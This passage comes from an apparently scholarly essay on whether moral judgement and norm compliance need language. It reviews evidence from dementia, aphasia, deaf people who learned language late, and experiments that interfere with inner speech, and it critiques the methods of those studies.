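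Both groups of patients were more lenient than healthy people towards failed attempts to cause harm. The people with dementia were also harsher about accidents. They gave more weight to what happened and less to what the person intended, much as J.W. did when he judged stories aloud. According to the study's abstract, the two groups of patients did not differ, but Capitani and colleagues say that those with dementia judged accidents more harshly than those with strokes. The study had only eight stroke patients, too few to rely on either statement. A later study of 21 people with this type of dementia found the same leniency towards failed attempts and harshness about accidents.

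Unusual judgements of intention cannot explain all the bad conduct. Someone who takes a bar of chocolate without paying doesn't need to judge anyone else's intentions. They seem to know that customers are supposed to pay, but not to care enough to do it.

### Do they really still know the rules?

The usual evidence that these patients know the rules is that they can still answer questions about them. In *Impairments in knowledge of social norms*, de Boer, van den Berg and colleagues (2024) asked 34 patients and 56 healthy people 22 yes-or-no questions about whether an act was socially acceptable. Twelve of the acts were unacceptable, such as spitting on the floor, and ten were acceptable, such as asking a colleague's age.

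On average, the patients wrongly accepted two of the twelve unacceptable acts and healthy people accepted one, a difference that was not statistically reliable. But the patients wrongly rejected five of the ten acceptable acts, while healthy people rejected two. For example, some patients thought it unacceptable to wear the same shirt twice in two weeks. This looks like the opposite of how such patients behave, since we might expect people who break so many rules to accept too much.

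A simpler explanation is that some patients answered "no" to nearly everything. That would produce few errors on the unacceptable acts and many on the acceptable ones, whatever they knew. Sixteen people in the study said "yes" to five or fewer of the 22 questions, and this was more common among the patients. De Boer and colleagues kept these people in the analysis. The test therefore cannot show that knowledge of prohibitions is intact, because a person could answer "no" to all twelve unacceptable acts without understanding any of them. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing two acts together and asking which is worse.

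### How close this comes to a double dissociation

A double dissociation requires patients who have lost one ability but kept another, and other patients with the reverse pattern. It is stronger evidence that the abilities are separate than a single dissociation, where one ability might survive merely because it is easier. If severe aphasia spares norm compliance, and frontotemporal dementia destroys it while sparing language, then a difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

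| | Severe aphasia | Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Mostly lost | Usable at first, but often weaker than normal |
| Stating norms | Very limited, because the answers require language | Often possible, though patients may call too many acts wrong |
| Everyday conduct | Seems mostly normal, on the basis of anecdotes | Often breaks norms, according to relatives and records |
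| Judging intentions in moral cases | Not tested | Unusual in several studies |

The two patterns fall short of this standard, mainly because of the evidence on aphasia. No study has given people with aphasia and people with frontotemporal dementia the same moral task, or measured their conduct in the same way. An absence of complaints about people with aphasia can't be compared with the questionnaires about theft and police records used for frontotemporal dementia. The people with aphasia who chose a present well mostly had mild or moderate impairments, so their results are weak evidence about people who have lost nearly all language.

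Frontotemporal dementia also spreads for years, whereas a stroke does its damage once. The dementia may weaken planning, emotion and memory at the same time, so a patient may break a rule for several reasons. It can also impair language. De Boer and colleagues excluded people with primary progressive aphasia, but their patients still named an average of 42 of 60 pictures, compared with 56 for healthy people, and listed about half as many animals (14 compared with 26).

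Frontotemporal dementia shows that being able to talk about norms is not enough to make someone follow them. The claim that people could follow norms without language depends entirely on the evidence from aphasia. A single person with global aphasia who was observed reliably following social rules in unfamiliar situations would support that claim more than many additional patients with dementia.

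### Dementias that affect both language and conduct

Some forms of frontotemporal dementia make the contrast less clear. Ehrlé and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for calling an act bad. Of their seven patients, two had the behavioural variant, one had primary progressive aphasia and four had a form that mainly affects planning and control. The scenes included a best friend secretly searching the participant's wallet and a stranger slapping someone the participant loved.

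Healthy people gave a purely moral reason, such as the effect on the victim, in 31% of their answers about harm to strangers, compared with 6% for the patients. About a quarter of the patients' answers about moral scenes fitted none of the researchers' categories, which never happened among the 52 healthy people. Some patients commented on the question instead of answering it. Others called an act bad and then said it was not serious or that nobody cared.

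The researchers expected the two people with the behavioural variant to do worst, but those two did not. Odd answers appeared in all forms of the disease, so Ehrlé and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a problem with language or forming concepts rather than with social understanding. That is plausible for the comments about the question, but the contradictions could also come from a person who remembers that an act counts as bad but no longer minds it. The study included only one or two patients with some forms of the disease, too few to separate these explanations. It does show that poor reasons do not reliably predict which patients will behave badly.

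Semantic dementia makes it harder to separate language neatly from conduct. Clinicians classify it as a form of primary progressive aphasia, but people who have it usually speak in fluent, grammatical sentences. They lose the meaning of words and, increasingly, knowledge of the things the words stand for. Schroeter and colleagues found an average rate of criminal or risky behaviour of 35%, nearly three times that for Alzheimer's disease. This average comes from only three studies with 191 people in all, and the difference in average rates from Alzheimer's disease was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease* gives a range of 21–55% for semantic dementia, and describes theft and traffic offences as typical.

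One explanation is that these people lose social concepts along with other concepts. A person who no longer understands what "belonging to somebody" means may pick up a stranger's bag without thinking of it as stealing. The study of patients who felt good after hard choices provides some support for this. Patients with poorer knowledge of social norms had more abnormal feelings, and scans linked the two through a bundle of fibres that connects the front of the temporal lobe, which is important for concepts, with the frontal lobe.

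If this explanation is right, semantic dementia shows that norm compliance depends on concepts, which is different from depending on sentences. By contrast, SA and GS, the men who found the number rules, could hardly use grammar but still understood many words. But semantic dementia also tends to spread into frontal areas that matter for emotion and self-control, so some patients may know whose bag it is and take it anyway. To tell which problem a patient has, a researcher could ask the patient to match pictures of bags to their owners, then observe what the patient does when a bag is left unattended.

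People with the nonfluent form of primary progressive aphasia would provide a cleaner comparison, because they lose grammar first and keep more of their concepts. Peristeri and colleagues' patients, who had this form, did badly on false-belief tasks, so they might also misjudge other people. Capitani and colleagues state that social behaviour is relatively preserved early in the progressive aphasias as a group, but that fits poorly with the figures for semantic dementia. Schroeter and colleagues give no separate rate for the nonfluent form. A rate close to that for Alzheimer's disease would suggest that losing grammar does little harm to conduct, even in a disease that spreads.

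## Moral understanding in deaf people who learned language late

SA, GS and PH had used language for decades before their brain damage, so their cases can't show whether people need language to acquire moral ideas. To find that out, researchers have to study people who grew up without enough language. Most of the people they have studied are deaf and have hearing parents.

Deafness doesn't itself delay language. Begby (2023) points out in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* that deaf children whose parents sign reach the usual milestones on time. But at least 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, who very rarely know a sign language when the child is born. Many of these children don't encounter a language they can fully perceive until years later. By then they have often also missed schooling, explanations and much of the talk around them, so it is hard to tell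 which of these losses matters for moral understanding.

### Chelsea

Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who had no language until she was 32. She was born with severe to profound hearing loss, which went untreated in the rural area where she grew up. She never went to school. Her home was supportive, and her family said she did chores and looked after younger siblings. She pointed, gestured and mimed to show what she needed, but the family had no system of signs.

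At 32 she received hearing aids and began lessons in spoken and signed English. She learned many words but very little grammar, and produced sentences such as "Two boy stand the play yard play." The researchers tested her repeatedly up to the age of 41.

| Test | Chelsea's results |
|---|---|
| Finding the missing part of a picture | Average to high average |
| Copying block patterns, solving jigsaws | Average to high average |
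| Writing symbols that match numbers, at speed | Impaired at first, average by the last session |
| Arranging pictures into a story | Impaired every time |
| Raven's Matrices (children's version) | From below the 0.01st percentile to the 9th |

On Raven's Matrices, she solved every item that only required her to continue a visual pattern, but just 20% of those that required her to work out how the shapes were related.

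Chelsea's brain scans were normal, so the main objection to the stroke studies, that the stroke also damaged areas needed for reasoning, doesn't apply to her. Like SA and GS, she knew many words but had very little grammar. Unlike Chelsea, the two men scored well above average at completing patterns of shapes. We would expect this difference if people need language to develop such reasoning but not to go on using it.

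We would also expect this if they need school. Baldo and colleagues reply that a lack of schooling should have lowered all of Chelsea's scores, and that her parents, who left school after the sixth and ninth grades, scored in the normal range. But six years of school is much more than none, and some tests depend on school more than others. People who never go to school still handle objects and notice when something is missing, but they may seldom see a story told in a row of pictures. Chelsea's scores on the symbol test improved as she got used to writing with a pencil, which shows how much unfamiliar materials can lower a score.

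None of these tests concerned right and wrong. The only evidence about her moral life is her family's report that she helped at home and cared for other children, which suggests she could follow at least some norms before she had a language.

### False beliefs in deaf children

There is much more evidence on theory of mind. Begby describes an influential 1995 study by Peterson and Siegal in which 65% of deaf children aged 8 to 13 with hearing parents failed a simple false-belief task. Hearing children usually pass such tasks at four or five. Russell, Hosie and colleagues, in *The development of theory of mind in deaf children*, tested deaf children aged 4 to 16 and found that significantly more of those aged 13 to 16 passed than of the younger children. This suggests that most of these children learn late rather than never. Martín, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development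 in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals*, suggest that earlier diagnosis and improved hearing devices may have narrowed the gap in newer groups.

Misunderstanding the question may explain some failures by children with little language, but not all of them, because delays also appear on tasks with very few words. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies in which deaf children's vocabulary and their understanding of embedded clauses predicted how well they did on such tasks.

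Written tests are a greater problem, because many deaf people read less easily than they sign. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing people at understanding sarcasm, double bluffs and second-order beliefs. The few native signers, who had signed from birth, did no better than the other deaf participants. Late language can't explain why the native signers did badly, but the test's format might. According to the review, the test was probably in writing and may have measured reading as well as theory of mind.

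### A new language in Nicaragua

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, an expanded centre for special education in Managua brought together deaf children who had no common language. They created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language, and later arrivals learned a richer version from them.

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed adolescent and adult signers for two years. According to Scientific American, participants saw a series of pictures in which one boy moves a toy while another is out of the room. They then chose the next picture, which showed the second boy returning and looking either where he had left the toy or where it now was.

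Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and failed the false-belief task. Those whose language developed during the two years also got better at understanding false beliefs. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two groups because the same people improved, and they had already spent many years among other people without learning to understand false beliefs. However, someone who learns signs for "think" and "know" probably also talks more with people who use them, so the improvement could come from the signs or from the conversations.

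The age at which people first encounter a language may also matter. *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* (2006), a study of 22 deaf people aged 7 to 39, suggests that access to sign language by age ten is important. The adults who improved in Pyers and Senghas's study had at least a rudimentary language as children.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tried to separate the effects of language from those of schooling. They tested four homesigners, deaf adults who communicate through gestures developed with their hearing families. They also tested six signers from the first group in Managua, who had been to school, and eight hearing Spanish speakers with very little schooling.

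The researchers avoided stories and picture sequences by letting participants experience a false belief themselves. Each participant chose the best of three plates of cookies and discovered the four cookies on the fullest plate were fake. They also tried to light a candle or cigarette and found the matchbox contained a key. They then earned a small reward for each correct prediction of what a newcomer would choose.

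| Group | Average schooling | Passed with cookies | Passed with matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0.5 years | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First group of signers | 10.5 years | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers | 0.4 years | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners did as well as the others at working out what somebody across a table could see. On the belief tasks, they consistently predicted that the newcomer would act on the truth, for example by choosing the plate with two real cookies, so they weren't guessing. Gagne and Coppola conclude that watching other people for a lifetime isn't enough to develop an understanding of false beliefs.

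Half of the hearing group passed the cookie task after almost no schooling, which is the best evidence that lack of schooling doesn't fully explain the homesigners' failure. But with so few people, a gap at least this large between the two groups would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The experimenters were also hearing, and Gagne and Coppola acknowledge that deaf people often find that hearing people know things they themselves have missed. A homesigner might therefore reasonably assume that the newcomer knew about the cookies.

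Half of the hearing group failed the test. These adults had spoken Spanish all their lives and worked on farms or in family businesses, and it is hard to believe they didn't know that people can be mistaken. Some may have found the game strange. These failures support Begby's argument that researchers give such tests too much weight relative to everyday behaviour. Gagne and Coppola themselves describe homesigners as sociable people who get on with family, friends and neighbours.

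### Words for minds, or talk about them

Begby distinguishes three ways language might help children understand other minds. It gives them words such as "believe" and "intend", and embedded clauses, which PH had lost. It also lets them take part in conversations, where they constantly find out that other people know and want different things.

PH did not need embedded clauses as an adult, but he may have needed them as a child. There is also some evidence that conversation plays a role in learning to understand minds. Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, cite research in which deaf children understood minds better when their mothers talked more richly about mental states. They also point out that a child can learn something about what a speaker wants and doesn't know even from "Where are my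 keys?", which contains no word for a mental state.

Conversation could help with moral ideas in a similar way. *The Roles of Shame and Guilt in the Development of Aggression* explains that children learn social rules by watching how others react to their own behaviour and to other people's. A deaf child who breaks a cup can see that her father is angry. If he then says, "I know you didn't mean to, but you should have been more careful," she may miss both the excuse and the reason she is still partly to blame. She would learn not to break cups but might take longer to learn that intentions and carelessness matter.

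### Moral reasoning in deaf students

The older studies of moral reasoning disagree. In *The structure of moral reasoning in hearing impaired students*, Sam (1984) interviewed 15 deaf students aged 12 to 15 about dilemmas devised by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg's method scores people's reasons more than their decisions. People appeal to punishment at stage 1, their own interests at stage 2, other people's approval at stage 3, and law and social order at stage 4. The deaf students reasoned at stages 1 and 2, whereas hearing students of that age were expected to reason at stages 2 to 4.

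In *The Structure of Moral Reasoning in Hearing-Impaired Students* (1988), students read each moral dilemma, watched it in American Sign Language and answered in whichever form of communication they preferred. Those who read better gave more advanced reasons (a correlation of 0.62), and the paper concludes that moral reasoning is related to language development. But reading ability also reflects schooling, and the study compared the students with published norms, not with native signers, so it can't separate the effects of late language from those of deafness or a poorer education. Its evidence is also mainly about how students justify moral judgments.

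*Sociomoral Reasoning in Congenitally Deaf Children as a Function of Cognitive Maturity* (Markoulis and Christoforou, 1991) compared 70 deaf children aged 7 to 13 with hearing children of similar age and social background, using pairs of stories about clumsiness, stealing and justice. The deaf children were behind on tests of logic, such as classifying objects, but their moral reasoning was about as mature. Markoulis and Christoforou suggest that the deaf children relied more on what they saw and on emotion. The result counts against a large moral deficit in deaf children generally, but it provides little evidence about the effects of learning language late, because the study did not compare early and late signers.

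### Moral judgement in early and late signers

Richardson and colleagues made the most relevant comparison, between 21 native signers, who had deaf parents, and 12 late signers, who had hearing parents and were first exposed to American Sign Language between the ages of three months and seven years. All the children were fluent signers by the time of the study, and the experimenters signed well, so trouble with written English can't explain the results.

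In one task, an experimenter signed a story and asked the children to predict or explain what the characters did. Sixteen of the native signers did this task. In the other task, the children saw pictures that ended with somebody harming another person, by accident or on purpose, and judged the character with a thumb up, down or sideways.

| Questions answered correctly | Native signers | Late signers |
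|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement, signed story | 91% | 70% |
| Moral judgement, pictures | 73% | 74% |
| False belief, signed story | 82% | 80% |
| False belief, pictures | 61% | 52% |

After the researchers adjusted for age, children who had started learning sign language later did worse on the moral questions about the signed story. General trouble with signing probably doesn't explain this, because late signers did as well as native signers on a sign comprehension test and on simple questions about the story. However, the comprehension test contained no words for mental states and no embedded clauses, so the late signers may have lacked some of the language most useful for the moral questions.

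The gap closed with the pictures because the native signers' score fell by 18 points, while the late signers' score hardly changed. This doesn't show that the late signers judged normally once the test no longer depended on language. The story may have given the native signers details about the characters' intentions that they were especially good at using, or the pictures may not have made it clear enough which harms were accidents. The late signers were also about a year older on average. After adjustment for age, longer delays still went with somewhat lower scores on the pictures, though the link wasn't statistically reliable (p = 0.10).

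The moral result needs to be replicated, because the researchers sorted the questions into categories only after they had seen that late signers did worse overall, and the group of 12 children was small. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the age at which these children were first exposed to sign language from the effect of who their parents were. Only the native signers could discuss a quarrel or a broken toy with their parents from the beginning.

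Brain scans suggest that the effects of learning language late may fade by adulthood. In late-signing children, the right temporo-parietal junction responded strongly both to stories about people's thoughts and to stories about their appearance or relationships. In native signers, it responded mainly to stories about thoughts. Richardson and colleagues found no such effect in adults who had learned language late, most of whom had first met sign language by the age of seven.

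### Learning an idea and using it later

The evidence on false beliefs fits the comparison of language to scaffolding quite well. Deaf children with less access to language usually come to understand false beliefs later, and some deaf adults in Nicaragua began to understand them as they learned more language. Language probably helps people acquire this ability, and at least some adults, such as PH, can still use it after losing most of their grammar.

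The same may be true of moral judgement, but the evidence is much weaker. The late signers' lower scores on the signed story suggest that early language helps children learn to judge harm. They don't show that children need it, since the late signers still answered 70% of the moral questions correctly and all of them had some language. The scores also don't show that adults keep using language whenever they judge somebody. No study seems to have given homesigners a moral task.

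Begby could reply that homesigners' ordinary social lives show that they understand other people well enough. Their social lives are good evidence that they can cooperate and follow many norms. But people can often do both without thinking about mistaken beliefs, which matter most when someone causes harm by accident. For example, a homesigner might be a considerate guest and still blame a host who served him the fake cookies thinking they were real.

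## Moral dilemmas while inner speech is occupied

Researchers can also test whether moral judgement uses words by keeping healthy adults' inner speech busy for a few seconds and seeing whether their judgements change. These adults have no brain damage that could explain a change, and researchers can compare each person's answers with and without the distraction. But because the participants still have all their language, the method can show whether adults normally use words to make moral judgements, but not whether they could make them without language.

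Only one published study seems to have occupied people's inner speech while they judged moral dilemmas and included a proper comparison task. Occupying inner speech had no detectable effect on their judgements, but occupying their visual imagery made them more willing to accept harming one person to save several. There is more evidence that inner speech helps people restrain impulses, which they often have to do to follow a norm.

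### Why the method needs two distractions

Verbal interference is a method for occupying inner speech. *What is the interference in “verbal interference”?* (Gerwien, von Stutterheim and Rummel, 2022) describes the common version, in which people repeat nonsense syllables such as "ba, da, ga" while they do a task that needs no speech. Repeating the syllables makes it hard to silently tell yourself something else. If people normally talk themselves through the task, they should do it worse or differently while repeating syllables.

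Any second task is distracting. Suppose 60% of people condemn a lie when they judge it in silence, but only 45% do while repeating syllables. They may have needed inner speech to see what was wrong with the lie, or they may have been paying less attention. To find out, researchers could have them tap a complicated rhythm instead. If 45% also condemn the lie while tapping, distraction alone could explain the drop. If 60% do, inner speech probably matters, provided that the tapping was as hard as repeating syllables. An easier rhythm would leave people more attention for the lie, which could itself explain the difference.

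Kean and colleagues set a demanding standard for such studies. Researchers should check how hard each second task is when people do it without the main task. They should show that the verbal task disrupts the main task reliably more than the wordless task does, because it isn't enough for one effect to be statistically significant and the other not. They should also show that the wordless task disrupts something else, since it might otherwise be too weak to serve as a comparison.

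### Words and pictures in moral dilemmas

Amit and Greene (2012), in *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means*, used dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Researchers call accepting the sacrifice a utilitarian judgement and rejecting it a deontological judgement. These labels describe only the person's answer, not the reasons for it.

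Joshua Greene theorizes that people reject the sacrifice mainly because of a quick emotional response, and accept it mainly through slower, controlled thought. Amit and Greene expected mental images to support rejecting the sacrifice and words to support accepting it. Images tend to provoke more emotion than words, and they are more specific. For example, a picture of a chair has to show a particular chair, while the word "chair" covers every kind. Someone who pictures the footbridge has to picture the push, but the idea of saving more lives is hard to picture and easy to express in words.

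In the first experiment, about 50 people saw a shape, such as a triangle with red stripes, and chose which of two other shapes was more like it. On half the trials they saw written descriptions instead of shapes. The researchers subtracted each person's accuracy with words from their accuracy with pictures to measure how visual their thinking was. The participants then rated how acceptable the sacrifice was in seven dilemmas. Relatively verbal people found it more acceptable, which is the more utilitarian judgement (the correlation between visual thinking and acceptability was −0.37). Controlling for education, political views or belief in God made little difference.

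This correlation is weak evidence that anyone used words to judge the dilemmas. The score accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the ratings. Because it is the difference between memory for words and memory for pictures, it may reflect a good memory for pictures as much as a poor memory for words. Somebody who remembers words well also doesn't necessarily use words to think about footbridge dilemmas.

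The second experiment was a more direct test. For each dilemma, the participant went through these steps:

1. They read the dilemma.
2. Ten shapes flashed up over five seconds, and they pressed a key to show whether each one matched the shape two places before it.
3. They saw the moral question for three seconds.
4. They did another five seconds of the shape task.
5. They saw the question again and answered on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

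For some dilemmas, participants saw the names of the shapes instead of the shapes, and for others they only waited. The researchers analysed the answers of 40 people, each of whom judged some dilemmas in every condition.

| Second task | Average acceptance of the sacrifice (log scale) | Difference from no second task |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering shapes | 0.55 | Higher (p = 0.04) |
| Remembering the names of shapes | 0.47 | None detected |
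| None | 0.46 | |

Amit and Greene don't state the base of the logarithm they used. If it was 10, these averages correspond to about 3.5 on the seven-point scale in the shapes condition and just under 3 in the other two.

Acceptance was also higher with shapes than with names (p < 0.01). People were about equally accurate on the two tasks, so distraction alone is unlikely to explain why only the shapes changed their judgements. Earlier work by Greene also suggested that general distraction should make people less utilitarian, but the shapes made them more so.

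Amit and Greene predicted that occupying people's inner speech with the names would lower acceptance of the sacrifice, on the assumption that people accept it partly by reasoning in words. Acceptance stayed almost the same.

In the third experiment, the researchers asked 370 people online what they pictured when they read a moral dilemma. Some read the footbridge dilemma, and others read a version in which diverting the trolley would kill one person as a side effect. Nearly all said they had pictured the events. Those who read the footbridge dilemma pictured the one victim more vividly than the five people in danger, while the others pictured both about equally vividly. People who pictured the one victim more vividly were less willing to accept the sacrifice. Vividness explained only part of the difference in judgments between the two dilemmas, and the finding relies on people's own reports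 of their images.

Greene told the radio station KALW (2012) that people may hear a description of an event, picture the event, and then respond emotionally to the picture. If so, they use language to understand the description but don't need it to respond. A person with severe aphasia who watched the push on film could then still object to it. They might have more trouble reasoning in favor of pushing if that reasoning depends on words, but the second experiment provided no evidence that it does.

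More recent evidence suggests that how people picture the scene also matters. In *The perspective-simulating mind*, people who imagined the footbridge from the outside found the sacrifice more acceptable than people who imagined it through their own eyes. This is another correlation, and some participants reported no visual image for at least one of their judgements. So mental images may strengthen an objection without being necessary for it.

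### How much can ten seconds of interference show?

The experiment didn't detect an effect of occupying words, but the group was small enough that it could have missed one. The statistics for the shape task imply a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, which is as large as that task's effect. If the estimate for the names was about as precise, occupying words could have changed people's judgements by nearly that much undetected. The experiment is evidence that images matter more than words in these dilemmas, but it is weaker evidence that words don't matter at all.

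The timing is another weakness. The participants read every dilemma as text with no second task, so they could talk to themselves while they read, and many probably had an opinion before the first shape name appeared. They also had three free seconds with the question, and could reason in words after the second task ended. However, the timing was the same in the task with shapes, which did change people's judgements. The interference therefore came early enough to affect some part of how people judged, though perhaps not their reasoning in words.

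Amit and Greene suggest two explanations. Words may play very little part in these judgements. Or people may notice interruptions to their deliberate reasoning and make up for them, but not notice interruptions to an automatic image. The second explanation is plausible given how much uninterrupted time participants had, and it would mean that the experiment never really blocked verbal reasoning.

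The shape task also may not have been purely visual. The circles, diamonds, squares, triangles and stars all have familiar names, and an easy way to remember them is to say the names silently. Participants who did this had both their images and their inner speech occupied. That wouldn't explain the difference between the two tasks, since the names presumably occupied inner speech as well. But the effect of the shapes might require blocking both images and words. Abstract patterns that are hard to name would have made a better comparison.

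Above all, the experiment lacks evidence that the verbal task could disrupt anything. Kean and colleagues ask for this kind of check on the wordless task because they are mainly concerned with studies that claim to have found a role for language. A study that finds no role for language needs the same check on its verbal task. Amit and Greene could have asked the same people to decide whether the names of two pictured objects rhyme, which is hard to do without inner speech. If remembering the names of shapes had disrupted rhyming but not moral judgement, the result would be much more convincing.

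Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. One would be fairly easy to run online with several hundred people, and worth doing, because this experiment is the closest anyone has come to switching off inner speech during a moral judgement.

### Mental load is not a test of language

Many more studies have distracted people with tasks that don't specifically target inner speech. *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2008) is the best known. A dilemma appeared on the screen character by character while a stream of digits scrolled past underneath. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, people in the harder condition had to press a key whenever they saw a 5, as well as decide whether to kill one person to save the others.

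The digit task made people slower to accept the sacrifice but no slower to reject it, and they accepted it no less often. Greene and colleagues concluded that utilitarian judgements depend on controlled thought, which the task interrupted.

Some controlled thought may consist of inner speech, but this experiment cannot show whether it does. Watching for a 5 takes attention, and a person can recognise the digit by its shape or by silently naming it. The experiment did not include an equally hard task without symbols for comparison, so the slower answers could come from a shortage of attention or working memory, or from disrupted inner speech. Only disrupted inner speech would tell us anything about language.

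*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes two later studies in which people made fewer utilitarian choices while they had to remember a pattern of dots. Such a pattern has no obvious name, so if the results are right, load can change moral judgement without occupying inner speech. The results are also a problem for Amit and Greene's account. Remembering dots should occupy visual memory, which they predict would make people more utilitarian. They could reply that remembering the dots occupies spatial memory and leaves people free to picture a man falling from a bridge, but they would need to test this.

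It isn't clear that load has much effect in the first place:

- Houston (2010), in the master's thesis *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks*, ran four online experiments with three different tasks. None of the tasks interfered with utilitarian judgements as Greene's theory predicts.
- Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, found no reliable difference between 143 people under load and 168 people without it. In a second experiment with about 1,100 people, those who had to answer quickly made utilitarian judgements 48.6% of the time, and those who had to wait made them 45.3% of the time. That difference wasn't reliable either.

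If distraction in general hardly changes people's answers, it is less surprising that ten seconds of shape names did not change them and more surprising that the shapes did. That is a reason to replicate the effect of the shapes before relying much on it.

Load may have a clearer effect on moral justification. People sometimes defend a moral judgement but can't give a reason for it, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. McHugh and colleagues (2023) tested 1,686 people in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* and found that those under load were less likely to give reasons. They had registered this prediction in advance, and their study was far larger than Amit and Greene's. The result fits the pattern in J.W. and in the people with aphasia who chose a present, whose choices were better than their explanations. But finding a reason also takes attention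 and memory, so it is unclear whether the load interfered with inner speech. Comparing a verbal task with an equally hard visual one could test this.

### Talking yourself out of it

A person who knows a rule and agrees with it can still break it on impulse. Someone who wants to interrupt a speaker, or take the last piece of cake before other guests have had any, has to stop themselves, and many people would do this partly by silently telling themselves to wait.

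Tullett and Inzlicht (2010), in *The voice of self-control*, tested whether occupying the inner voice makes such restraint harder. Participants did a Go/No-Go task, in which they had to respond quickly to one signal and hold back in response to another, while also doing either a verbal or a spatial task. They made more "Go" responses with the verbal task than with the spatial one, which the researchers interpret as more impulsive behaviour. The difference was larger in a version of the Go/No-Go task that required switching.

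Distraction alone can't explain the difference, since people had a second task in both conditions, but a difference in difficulty between the two tasks could. The result for the switching version suggests that inner speech might help people remember what they are supposed to do, more than it strengthens their will to do it. People soon respond out of habit if the rule stays the same, but when it changes they have to keep in mind which rule applies now, and silently saying "not that one" is a convenient reminder.

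The game also differs from a moral situation because people are not tempted to press a key the way they are tempted to take cake, and pressing it harms no one. The experiment supports only the claim that inner speech can help healthy adults follow a rule they have already accepted. It did not test whether they need words to see that the rule is fair. The result also does not imply that people with severe aphasia would behave impulsively, since they may have learned other ways to stop themselves, such as a habit of keeping their hands in their lap until everyone has been served.

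Researchers have also applied the method to the disk puzzles that measure planning, with conflicting results. Phillips, Wynn and colleagues (1999), in *The role of memory in the Tower of London task*, found that adults did somewhat better while repeating speech, although more demanding second tasks impaired them whether or not the tasks were verbal. Williams, Bowler and Jarrold (2012) found that repeating speech made typical adults considerably worse at the same puzzle but had no such effect on autistic adults. People may be able to solve these puzzles with or without words, and differ in which they prefer. If so, a group's average would depend on which approach its members preferred.

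Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan published the broadest survey of this research in 2023, a review of 101 papers. They included only papers that used a control task as well as verbal interference. They concluded that inner speech probably helps people remind themselves what to do, keep to the current rule and switch to a new one. It also seems to help them do mental arithmetic and remember things that have familiar names. They found less evidence that it helps with theory of mind. This last finding is more credible because Lupyan believes that words help people think.

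Tullett and Inzlicht's result fits the review well. The lack of an effect in Amit and Greene's experiment also fits, though more loosely. People read a footbridge dilemma once and answer it, so they have little to remind themselves of. Inner speech might matter more in moral problems that take days, such as keeping a promise to drive a neighbour to hospital next week or working through a disagreement about how to divide an inheritance. No one could repeat syllables for that long, so this method is poorly suited to studying the moral reasoning that words seem most likely to help.

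### Does repeating syllables block language?

Kean and colleagues also object that, even in well-controlled studies, repeating syllables or words mostly engages the brain areas that produce and perceive speech sounds, not the language network. People who think that language supports reasoning usually mean words and grammar, not speech sounds. If repeating "ba, da, ga" makes a task harder, the person may have needed the speech areas to rehearse something, as they would to hold a phone number in mind. If the task gets no harder, the language network may still have been free to help.

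The criticism weakens the case against a role for language as well as the case for one. Kean and colleagues use it mainly against researchers who report that verbal interference harms thinking, but someone who believed that people judge in sentences could also use it to dismiss any study in which saying syllables made no difference to moral judgement.

This objection applies only partly to Amit and Greene's experiment, because participants had to recognise and remember written words. But they saw the same five words repeatedly, and could have compared them by appearance or sound without thinking about their meaning. The task also contained no sentences, so it required little use of grammar.

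A task that occupied the language network would have to involve meaning and grammar. Participants might listen to a stream of sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin" and press a key whenever one described something impossible. The comparison task could be to listen to melodies and press a key at each wrong note, since music doesn't engage the language network. But nobody can follow spoken sentences while reading a dilemma, so participants would fail to understand the dilemma whether or not they needed language to judge it. Researchers would have to present the dilemma in a silent film and let participants answer by pointing.

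## People who report no inner voice, and inner speech in aphasia

Repeating syllables occupies a person's inner speech for a few seconds, but some people say they have hardly any inner speech. If they make moral judgments and behave like everyone else, moral thought probably doesn't need it. However, they may have inner speech without noticing it. Aphasia poses a similar problem, because a person who cannot speak aloud may still talk silently to themselves.

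### What people with little inner speech find harder

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, drew on 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think. One item asked whether they think about problems by holding a conversation with themselves. The researchers recruited 46 people with low scores for inner speech and 47 with high scores, and gave them four tasks:

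- **Memory:** Five written words appeared one at a time, and participants typed them in order. Some lists contained words that sound alike, such as "bought", "sort" and "taut".
- **Rhyme:** Participants saw two pictures and judged whether the names rhymed, as "sock" and "clock" do.
- **Switching:** They alternately added 3 to one number and subtracted 3 from the next. In one version, nothing on the screen reminded them which to do.
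- **Comparison:** They judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were exactly the same picture. People are usually slower to tell two different cats apart than a cat and a dog, perhaps because both cats call up the same word.

| Measure | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Reliable link with inner speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words recalled in the right place, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 | Yes, across all lists (p = 0.011) |
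| Rhymes with similar spelling | 92.0% | 84.5% | Yes, across all pairs (p = 0.005) |
| Rhymes with different spelling | 83.8% | 77.8% | Yes, as above |
| Switching without a reminder | 94.6% | 93.2% | No |
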